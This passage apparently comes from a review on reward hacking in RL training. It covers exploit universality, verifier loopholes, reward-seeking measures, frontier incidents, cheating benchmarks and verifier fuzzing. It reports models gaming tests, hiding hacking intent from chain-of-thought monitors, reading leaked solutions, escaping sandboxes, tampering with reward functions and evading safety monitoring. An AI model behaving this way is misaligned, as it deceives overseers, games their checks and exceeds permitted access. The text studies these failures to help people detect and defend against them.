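Consider a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives on every task. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, which is roughly the pass rate $V$. On a task that accepts the wrong answer, the advantage is $1-V$, which makes the answer more common. On a task that rejects it, the advantage is $-V$, which makes it less common. If a share $u$ of the tasks accept the answer, and every task has an equal influence, the average push is

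$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V$$

The share $u$ is the answer's universality. Training pushes the answer up when its universality is above the current pass rate and down when it is below. At a pass rate of 40%, an answer that works on 60% of tasks gets a push of +0.20, while an answer that works on one task in 64 gets −0.38. If the pass rate later reaches 80%, the first answer's push becomes −0.20, so training can spread an exploit early in a run and suppress it later. An answer that works on every task never gets a negative push.

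Models give the same wrong answer more often on some tasks than on others, so the full version of the rule weights the tasks. A task gets more weight if the model often gives the answer there, and if an update on that task strongly affects the others. Suppose that 5 tasks out of 100 accept an answer, and that the model gives it 10% of the time on those tasks and 0.1% of the time on the rest. The answer's universality is 5%, but about 84% of the model's attempts at it are on tasks that accept it. Because few of the attempts fail, training on the other tasks does little to make the answer less frequent.

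Li and colleagues checked the weighted rule against an exact calculation of how the other tasks changed the odds of a wrong answer relative to the correct one. The rule predicted the right direction for 93% of 28 averages but only 70% of individual measurements. Effects it leaves out were about as large as the one it describes. The rule is useful for judging which loopholes are likely to spread, but it doesn't provide an exact threshold.

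### The multiplication experiment

Each of the 64 problems is a product of two digits from 2 to 9, and every response is a two-digit string from 00 to 99. With only 100 possible responses, Li and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of each one throughout training. Their model had about 100,000 parameters, far fewer than a modern language model. Before reinforcement learning, they trained it to solve some problems reliably and others rarely. In 3% of the examples, they included wrong answers that the verifier would later accept. The model started with an accuracy of 44.1% and a hack fraction of 0.128.

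The verifier always accepted one wrong answer per problem. When that answer was different for each problem, the hack fraction fell to 0.025 on average, and accuracy rose to 97.4%. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the hack fraction ended at 0.160, and accuracy reached only 84.0%.

Of the ten runs with full sharing, nine ended with hack fractions between 0.02 and 0.22, and one ended at 0.56. The median was 0.11, slightly below the starting value, and the mean would also have been below it without the run at 0.56. Full sharing clearly weakened training's tendency to remove the error, but it did not reliably make the error more common.

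The result also depended on the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the parameters. Li and colleagues had used the smallest learning rate that brought the verifier reward within 0.001 of the best, since a developer could apply that rule without knowing the true reward. The average change in the hack fraction at four learning rates was as follows:

| Learning rate | Each problem has its own wrong answer | All problems share one |
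|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 (selected) | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

Sharing raised the final hack fraction at every learning rate in the table, but whether training suppressed or amplified the error depended on the learning rate. With full sharing, the verifier reward ended at 0.997 or higher in all four cases, so it did not show which runs had amplified the error.

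Most of these runs used exact probabilities instead of sampled responses. When the researchers used GRPO with eight sampled responses per problem, the hack fraction fell by 0.103 without sharing and rose by 0.663 with full sharing. The change went from negative to positive when about 27% of the problems shared the wrong answer. This setup is closest to what developers do, and amplification was much clearer than in the main experiment.

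To test whether shared parameters caused the effect, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the starting model, so that an update on one problem could not affect another. In the ordinary model, the hack fraction rose by 0.021 each time the number of problems sharing an answer doubled. With separate copies, it rose by 0.002 per doubling, which is compatible with no effect. Even when all the problems accepted the same wrong answer, the copies reached 95.9% accuracy. These results are strong evidence that updates from other problems made the shared error harder to remove.

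Another experiment varied universality and the false-positive rate separately, each by a factor of eight. Universality explained 43% of the variation in how training changed the odds of accepted wrong answers relative to correct ones, and the false-positive rate explained 12%. But the researchers kept the starting model's total rate of accepted wrong answers fixed. In practice, a verifier that accepts more kinds of wrong answer will usually accept more of the wrong answers the model already gives, so a high false-positive rate could matter more than this comparison suggests.

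In another experiment, the starting model gave the same wrong answer about equally often on every problem, and only the share of problems that accepted it varied. Even when half the problems accepted the answer, the ordinary model suppressed it more than a model with separate parameters for each problem did. Training on tasks that reject a trick can therefore reduce its use on tasks that accept it, provided the model tries the trick on both. When every problem accepted the answer and the learning rate was 0.003, the hack fraction rose by 0.439.

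Li and colleagues suggest that universality could explain why earlier studies disagree. The errors in Zhang's leaky test suites were specific to single tasks and did not spread, while the exploit in Countdown-Code worked on every task and sometimes took over. This is only a hypothesis, because nobody has measured universality in either setting, and it doesn't fit all the results. Training suppressed task-specific errors in the multiplication experiment, but in Zhang's they kept roughly the same share of the rewarded programs. In Countdown-Code, six of the eight models did not learn the exploit when they trained with reinforcement learning alone. An exploit can spread only after a model starts to produce it, and Li and colleagues had planted theirs in advance.

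### Two patches that remove the same number of errors

A developer with limited time may have to choose which errors to fix. Li and colleagues simulated this choice with a verifier that accepted two wrong answers to each of 64 problems. One wrong answer was the same for every problem, and the other was unique to each problem. One patch made the verifier reject the shared answer, and the other made it reject the 64 unique ones. Each patch eliminated 64 false positives, so an auditor who counted errors would rate the patches equally.

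At the selected learning rate, accuracy reached 98.7% after the patch to the shared answer and 90.9% after the other patch, a difference of 8 points. At the next higher learning rate, the difference averaged 38 points, with an uncertainty range of 22 to 55, and the patch to the shared answer did better in 9 of 10 runs. The verifier reward was at least 0.973 in every condition, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen no problem with either patch.

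Some of this difference arose because the starting model gave the two kinds of wrong answer with different frequencies. In a model with separate parameters for each problem, the patches still differed by 6 points for this reason. Subtracting those 6 points leaves about 32 points due to sharing at the higher learning rate, but only 2 at the lower one, where the effect could be zero. The case for fixing shared errors first is therefore stronger when training makes large updates, although fixing them did no worse on average at either learning rate.

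A stronger penalty for drifting from the reference copy was a poor substitute for a patch. When the accepted wrong answer differed for each problem, a strong penalty kept the hack fraction at its starting value, whereas ordinary training had reduced it. Accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty preserves the starting model's proportions of correct and wrong answers among those accepted, so it helps only if training would otherwise increase the share of wrong ones.

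### Models that list answers instead of finding a rule

In the multiplication experiment, a shared loophole was a single string. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a shared method in full-size language models. Each task describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model must write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier applies the rule to the trains in the task and checks whether it gives the right labels.

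A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name. The list contains no general rule, so it couldn't classify a new train. The names differ from task to task, but the method works on every task because they all use the same flawed kind of check.

To detect the shortcut, the researchers tested each response again on a copy of the task in which the trains and cars had new names but the same colours and other attributes. A real rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list of train names fails because those names no longer exist. The researchers counted a response as a shortcut if it passed the original check and failed the renamed one.

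Each model attempted 1,000 tasks, half of them easier and half harder:

| Model | Shortcuts, easier half | Shortcuts, harder half | Hardest 250 tasks solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 1 | 82 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 331 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 2% |
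| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |

Shortcuts were far more common on hard tasks, which fits the earlier finding that exploits help most on tasks a model rarely solves without them. But difficulty alone doesn't explain the shortcuts. At low effort, GPT-5 mini solved few of the hardest tasks and never used a shortcut. With more reasoning, it found more real rules and also more shortcuts. GPT-5 nano produced nearly three quarters of all shortcuts.

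Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because they found none in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or the Ministral models, which they class as not trained with RLVR. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo-3 models that did go through RLVR never used a shortcut. Comparing the two larger OLMo models is more informative. OLMo-3.1 had a longer period of reinforcement learning than OLMo-3 under the same setup, and it produced 13 shortcuts, while OLMo-3 produced none.

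The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues, who trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original check and the other with the renamed check. They scored both copies with both checks, with a maximum reward of 10. For the copy trained with the original check, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Its score on the original check then kept rising while its score on the renamed check levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by the end. For the copy trained with the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero.

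There was only one run of each kind, so the timing could differ in a repeat. The absence of a gap under the renamed check is easy to explain, because a list of names earns nothing there. The original verifier accepted the method on every task, so no task discouraged it. After the renaming, the verifier rejected it on every task. That one change closed the loophole across the whole training set, whereas gaps in separate test suites would each need their own repair.

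Renaming catches only solutions that depend on names. A model could still write a long rule that describes each eastbound train by its combination of colours and lengths. That rule would pass after renaming because the attributes don't change, but it might fail on new trains. A developer could look for this loophole by testing the rule on trains the model has not seen.

Some responses made the list look like a rule, for example by calling a train eastbound if it has any one of several named cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal an exploit as well as use it. But the verifier gave no extra reward for concealment, and the prompt asked for a rule, so the model may just have put its list into the requested form.

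### Varied training and strategies that transfer

Developers can limit how widely a particular trick works by training on many kinds of task with different verifiers. A list of train names is useless on a programming exercise, and a trick that rewrites one test harness may fail on another. But variety might also favour a more general strategy of working out what each verifier accepts and producing that.

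Researchers have begun to predict such changes with equations that resemble those of population genetics. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how common a behaviour will become from two measurements made before reinforcement learning: how often the model already shows the behaviour, and how much more reward the behaviour earns than the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group of responses. Beam's developers fitted a single learning constant to one run. Across 318 runs, the predicted gains in the components of the reward correlated with the actual gains at 0.79. With the same constant, they could also predict whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions. An exploit's average advantage on a mixed set of tasks depends partly on how many of the tasks it works on, so universality should matter in this kind of prediction too.

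*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a model's traits more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose a training run allows 100,000 attempts. With 10 environments, the model gets 10,000 attempts at each, which may be enough to learn the skills specific to each one. With 1,000 environments, it gets only 100 attempts at each. But the model can learn a strategy that transfers perfectly from all 100,000 attempts in both cases, so that strategy's advantage over environment-specific skills grows with the number of environments.

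*Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post on the same question, explores this idea with a toy model. It divides a model's responses into those that involve reasoning about how to get reward and those that rely on local skills, meaning habits that suit one environment. The expected reward in an environment is

$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,l$$

where $p$ is the probability of reward-seeking reasoning, $s$ is the average reward when the model reasons that way, and $l$ is the average reward when it doesn't. Training can change all three, and a change in one environment can partly carry over to others. In simulations, reward-seeking won once the number of environments passed a critical level. The rarer it was at the start, the more environments it needed.

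This result assumes that reward-seeking earns more reward than local skills at the start, on average, and transfers between environments at least as well as they do. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also transfers between environments but is not a form of reward-seeking. Varied training could therefore favour general honest ability just as much, particularly if most verifiers have no loophole a model can use. Another commenter thought the toy model should include how hard each skill is to learn, which could favour either strategy.

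Experiments on whether RLVR produces reward-seeking have given mixed results. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training and used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader and another authority, such as its users, wanted different things. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to public versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. An Olmo 3 model did learn to use a shared loophole in Helff and colleagues' training run, so a model may be able to learn one widely accepted trick without acquiring a general tendency to please its grader. Neither study of reward-seeking varied the mix of training tasks, so neither directly tests the prediction about variety.

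## Reading the signs of exploitation in large training runs

Most of the experiments so far used small models and loopholes that the researchers had planted or already knew about. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, publish less detail but train on many more tasks and for much longer. They and outside evaluators report exploits from both training and testing. Training reinforces an exploit that passes the check, whereas in testing the model's parameters stay fixed, so an exploit inflates the score without changing the model. An exploit during training is direct evidence of an error in the reward, while one in a test shows how the model behaves when it gets an opportunity, and the cause of that behavior may lie anywhere in its earlier training.

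### The cases of 2025

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known early case from training, which involved a frontier reasoning model at OpenAI. During reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the model found ways to make the test harness report success without solving the task. It often stated its plan in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. A second language model that read this reasoning caught many more hacks than one that saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the model for reasoning that the monitor flagged. With enough of this training, the model stopped writing down its intention to hack but kept hacking.

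METR's June report from the same year, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, describes several models that exploited scoring code or gaps in task design during testing. METR found the cases by reading unusually high-scoring runs and by having other models flag suspicious ones. OpenAI's o3 hacked in about 30% of runs on one set of research-engineering tasks, but in under 1% on a broader set of software tasks. METR suggested that the difference was partly because o3 could read the scoring code in the research tasks.

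In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) taught a model about possible hacks and then trained it in coding environments from the company's production runs. The model's scores on all six tests of wider misbehaviour began to worsen at about the point where hacks succeeded in more than 2% of attempts. In a comparison run on the same environments, the researchers penalised hacking, and the scores did not worsen. This comparison separates the effect of rewarded hacking from the effect of reinforcement learning in general.

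### Faults in Anthropic's own training runs

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes exploitation in production training, during reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview. In February 2026, staff noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes on tasks that didn't. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, restarted from an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments.

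Staff could see both signs in the model's ordinary output without knowing in advance which reward was faulty. The notes were a useful warning because they appeared even where they weren't rewarded, which suggests the habit had spread from tasks that did reward it. The honesty reward probably came from a learned judge, so its half of the case is weaker evidence about test suites or answer checkers.

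By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. An automated review covered every environment before and during training, but a person had to rule on each flag, and reviewers could not keep up. In April the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them. The flags covered broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as loopholes, so this figure is not the share of environments with a loophole.

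Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. Given Baker and colleagues' result, that is a reason to trust the model's stated reasoning somewhat less when looking for hacks.

### Training on 80 flawed environments

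Anthropic suspected that faults like these had contributed to several incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems during security tests. To find out how a model would turn out without any vetting of its training environments, the company trained an Opus-class model (Opus is one of its lines of large models) on 80 real reinforcement-learning environments. It chose each environment because monitoring had caught a model hacking it during at least one real training run, or because a quality review had found it hackable.

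Anthropic then tested the trained model in simulated scenarios, where another language model made up the result of every action so that no real systems were at risk. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to its developer and outside companies. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It also tried repeatedly to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Anthropic ran the security simulations on the same model from before the extra training and on several of its public models, and none of them misbehaved to the same degree.

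In this experiment, Anthropic used tests to measure the effects of training. The results are good evidence that rewarding hacks can lead to much worse behaviour than the hacks themselves. The before-and-after comparison alone can't rule out that any extra reinforcement learning would have caused some of this behaviour, but the run in which MacDiarmid and colleagues penalised hacking makes this less likely.

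It is harder to say how much of the effect would appear in an ordinary run, because all 80 environments had a known flaw. In a normal mix, most tasks reward honest work. Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment suggests that those tasks would counteract the effect, since problems that rejected a shared wrong answer made the model less likely to give it elsewhere. Anthropic's public models did train on such a mix, including some flawed environments, and behaved better. But they also went through alignment training, which Anthropic found can substantially reduce hacking, so it is unclear whether the mix or the alignment training made the difference.

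### Whether a model follows its grader

A model that exploits its reward and a model that pursues the intended goal behave alike where the reward is accurate. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the study of o3 mentioned earlier, presents a way to tell them apart. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

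The researchers made two copies of the same model. They trained one on invented articles and papers that described a grader rewarding some feature $f$ and another authority, such as the developer, preferring the opposite. The other copy read documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then did the same task, and the measure is the difference in how often they showed the feature:

$$\text{grader gap} = P(f \mid \text{grader wants } f) - P(f \mid \text{developer wants } f)$$

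The gap is zero if the model ignores both the grader and the developer. It is also zero if the documents only drew the model's attention to the feature, because both sets of documents mention it. A positive gap means that the model gives more weight to the grader's wishes than to the developer's.

In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish without it. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, or the reverse. The model broke its promise at these rates:

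| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any of the documents. Telling it that its grader rewards finishing changed the rate little, and telling it that its developers want honesty did not lower it.

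A single task about promises could be a special case, so the researchers also used three neutral matters of coding style, such as which form of loop to write. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap rose during training. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents put two other authorities in conflict, such as users and a fictional European regulation, so the model had not just become more obedient to authorities in general. However, the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. All these versions also came from one training run and had received no safety training, so the released o3 may have behaved differently.

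The measure also passed a check on two models that the research organisation Redwood Research had trained to hack, described in the companion post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The gap was 86 points for the model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The gap changed far less for the model based on Kimi K2.5, which agreed with Redwood's view that this model had taken up hacking less thoroughly.

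None of this establishes that o3's rewards contained errors. A perfect verifier gives an intended-goal model and a reward-seeker the same reward, so reward-seeking could grow with or without errors. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts this growth when training is varied enough, though the similar experiment on public Olmo models did not find it. A growing grader gap is better read as a warning about the next loophole, because a model that already attends to what its grader rewards is likely to rely less on chance to find one.

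A model's written reasoning is an incomplete guide to whether it is exploiting its grader. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that the two o3 versions reasoned openly about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took an action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such an action without reasoning openly about the grader. Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.8, in which this kind of monitor detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. However, a model may be aware of its grader and still do the task properly.

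### Measured rates in terminal tasks

The most dramatic case in testing came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a security benchmark escaped their offline sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. Such incidents show what models can do, but to learn how often models cheat, evaluators have to give many of them the same opportunities.

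Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, did so with 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands on a computer. They extended the method of the earlier Wordle experiment, in which a hidden solution lay within the model's reach. Here each task's file system contained an extra folder holding the official solution and the tests, as if someone had left them there by mistake. A program recorded every access to those files, so no person or language model had to judge whether a hack had occurred. Five agents did every task under five sets of instructions, with these results:

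| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended shortcuts | Told of an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

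A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Roth and colleagues consider this the most realistic condition, since a developer can forbid cheating but can't name a loophole that nobody has found. Gemini's rate rose under the same warning, but with one run per task, a difference of 12 points could be chance. For the same reason, the table isn't enough to rank Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

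The researchers call their rates a lower bound because the program detects only the hacks they planted. But the rates may be too high in another respect. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them, so agents that received no warning had not been told of any rule against it. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them, and the program still counted this as a hack. The rates under the general warning are therefore more informative than those without a warning, but even they measure whether an agent opened the files, not whether it used them.

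Hacking was more common on harder tasks, which fits the results from small models. It was less expected that half of the first hacks came in the first quarter of a run. Agents seem to have come across the files while looking around at the start more often than they turned to them after a long failure.

### Longer tasks and larger gaps

An agent that spends hours on a large program has more chances to diverge from what its tests check. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured this on 30 tasks in which an agent builds a complete system from a written specification. The smallest is a parser of about 1,500 lines and the largest an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can run one set of tests, which checks each feature separately. A hidden set checks the same features in combination, as the specification requires. The measure is the difference between the two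 pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests on tasks of every size, but the gap grew with size. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000. The figure Zhang cites, a growth of 28 points for every tenfold increase in code, comes from this benchmark. The detailed results give 27 points, and this is the growth in the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. At that rate, doubling the size of a program adds about 8 points. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, so some small tasks had large gaps and some large tasks had small ones.

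The researchers call $\Delta$ the reward hacking gap, but most of it did not come from deliberate exploits. In a typical failure, an agent wrote a database whose features worked separately but failed when combined. The database passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. A model that pursued the intended goal but had limited skill could write the same program. More capable models had smaller gaps, which also suggests limited skill rather than deliberate exploitation. Adding combined tests to the visible set cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but raised it by 25 points on a compiler task, perhaps because the compiler was too hard.

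One deliberate exploit did occur on the compiler task, and it shows that selection can favour an exploit without any training. The agent was part of a search procedure that generated many candidate programs and kept those with the best visible scores. One candidate was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers, passing 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the hidden ones. The procedure chose the second candidate, and a training run that rewarded the visible score would favour it for the same reason.

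The size of the gap on the tasks in question matters more than its cause when judging a verifier. A test suite that is adequate for a short program may accept mostly wrong work on a long one, and training will reinforce that work whether or not it was a deliberate exploit.

### Whether exploitation is becoming rarer

The newest comparison across developers gives grounds for optimism. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public record of safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. These are nine of the results, some of them as Faisal reports them:

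| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven lowest places. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5. Every Gemini 4 model cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, though it may not be fair to compare the larger ones with a Flash model.

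The small differences near the top deserve little weight. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheats in one of them adds 4 points to its average, so nearly all of Opus 5.5's 4.1% could come from a single scenario. The confidence interval for that figure runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The measure also covers misconduct other than exploiting verifiers. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is at least careless, but it needn't involve an error in a scoring program. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

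Anthropic is less optimistic, writing in a later assessment of the incidents in which its models attacked real systems that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance. It made this statement about training just after a period in which it had produced environments faster than it could check them. Gray Swan's figures are about testing, so both can be true if developers are spending more effort to get a lower rate, or if they are suppressing the behaviour faster than they are fixing the rewards.

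The same assessment contains some evidence of suppression. Anthropic rebuilt a security exercise that had no solution within its permitted limits. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also measured biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify continuing the task. Adding more alignment training to reinforcement learning reduced this tendency, and Anthropic thinks this may explain part of the improvement. If so, the newer models behave better at least partly because of the added training, and their scores are weak evidence of how many faulty rewards remain.

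Other evaluators are also less optimistic about testing. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a September review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models do so in more sophisticated ways. Those reviews came out before the models at the top of Gray Swan's table, so the trend may have reversed since. The newest models may also have learned to avoid the kinds of cheating that evaluators now look for. Repeating a fixed set of tests on successive models from the same developer would help, but only if the tests stay private and still contain opportunities to cheat that the models are inclined to take.

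### What a low rate in tests leaves open

How often a model cheats depends heavily on the test. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other benchmarks. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass only by writing special cases. All four models did so on 78% to 100% of the tasks. In EvilGenie, another set of coding tasks, they hacked at most 2% of the time. Claude Opus 5 was one of the four, so within a few months evaluators had measured its cheating at no more than 2%, at 14%, at 17% and at no less than 78%. The ranking of the models also depends on the test, since GLM-5.2 hacked the most of the four on the terminal tasks and the least on ImpossibleBench.

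Of these, ImpossibleBench most resembles the first section's example of a rounding test with the wrong expected value. If a training set contained such tests, these models would produce the exploit almost immediately, and their 2% result on EvilGenie would not have predicted this.

The measured rate of cheating also depends on how hard evaluators look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, examined 1,518 runs by 22 models on security exercises. It found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs when the prompt contained no warning. Two earlier audits of the same benchmark had found it in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs, respectively. The audits covered different models, and the 0.3% figure also counts failed runs, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, a difference this large is a reason to ask how an evaluator looked for cheating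 before being reassured by a low rate.

Testing models only on easier tasks can also hide exploitation. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 frontier models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Some models almost never took the shortcuts, but they cheated more often on harder variants of the tasks. Thaman suggests that later training suppresses hacking only when the model can find an honest solution. Training sets contain many tasks where it can't, because developers choose problems that the model can't yet solve reliably.

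Even if a model hacked as rarely in training as in a test, a rate of 0.8% would produce about 42,000 hacks in a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's.

A model that has learned to follow its grader behaves honestly in a test if it infers that the test rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues saw this when their prompt openly stated the conflict between grader and user. Some models recognised the set-up as a test and sided with the user, in one case because graders would reward that. To get around this, the researchers taught beliefs through training documents, but an ordinary evaluation has no such protection. One would therefore expect a low rate of exploitation both from a model that pursues the intended goal and from a reward-seeker that has understood the evaluation.

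Tests for cheating cannot detect some faulty rewards. The wrong programs that passed Zhang's leaky tests were honest mistakes, so a model trained with those tests would score well for integrity even though its training reward was wrong on many tasks. Developers can also deliberately weaken the link between reward and conduct. With inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that an exploit is acceptable there, which can keep the habit from spreading to other situations even though the exploit still earns reward.

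Cheating in a test also doesn't establish that a model learned to exploit its verifier during training. The model may have learned to cheat from its pre-training or from another model's examples, as in Countdown-Code, or the prompt may have seemed to allow it. To judge a verifier, a developer needs records of what it accepted. At regular checkpoints, the developer can apply a stricter check to a sample of accepted responses to estimate the share that are wrong on each task. A steady share, as in Zhang's runs, suggests ordinary mistakes, while a share that rises along with the verifier reward suggests that the model is learning a loophole. This rise can appear in the training records long before the finished model is tested.

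## Repairing a verifier and testing the repair

Developers can remove loopholes from a verifier, which is the best reply to the concern about them. A program's errors are regular, so a model can exploit them, but a developer can also find and fix them. When a program accepts a wrong response, a developer can change the code, submit the same response again and check that the program now rejects it. Nobody can test a correction to a human rater's lapse of attention in this way.

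*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes a repair of this kind. In its tasks, an agent uses simulated smartphone apps, and a verifier compares the agent's actions with a reference sequence. The verifier matches details such as message IDs exactly and uses a language-model judge to check whether free text agrees with the reference. When the researchers used this verifier as a training reward, the agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complex code. The judge accepted these answers even though they contained nothing useful. The researchers then had the judge also check the style of each answer, in the same way for every task. This stopped the exploit, and they reported no further hacking in follow-up runs.

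Such a loophole is easy to miss in advance. Froger and colleagues tested the verifier by altering reference sequences in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict, but they note that this catches only behaviour someone anticipated. They also compared its verdicts with human labels on 450 runs by various models, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. But an agent that has never trained against the judge is unlikely to send it pages of code, so accuracy on ordinary runs is little evidence that the verifier can withstand this kind of exploit.

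A developer can search for verifier errors more thoroughly by following a fixed order. The developer probes the verifier before training, ranks the errors by how readily the model produces them, fixes them, tries to exploit the repaired verifier, and then scores a sample of training outputs with a stronger check.

### Probing the verifier before training

Fuzzing is a software-testing method that feeds a program many generated inputs to expose its errors. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray applies it to verifiers. The procedure starts from tasks with known answers and generates many kinds of wrong responses, such as a response that mentions the right number early but ends with a different one. Both the verifier under test and a stricter one then check each response. Any response that passes the first and fails the second is a possible exploit.

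Ray planted bugs in three small verifiers and then added the missing checks one at a time. One verifier marked arithmetic, one marked tool calls (structured requests to another program), and one marked short Python programs. The counts show how many wrong responses still passed:

| Verifier | At first | After each added check |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100 of 120 | Marked final answer: 28; no contradictory answers: 28; exact number: 0 |
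| Tool calls | 437 of 500 | Right tool: 374; right values: 187; no extra fields: 124; no duplicates: 62; exact format: 0 |
| Programs | 55 of 100 | Ignore printed output: 26; hidden tests: 0 |

The check for contradictory answers removed nothing, perhaps because the previous check had already caught the same cases. A developer who had not rerun the wrong responses after each change could have credited this check with an improvement. The paper notes that the zeros apply only to the responses Ray generated.

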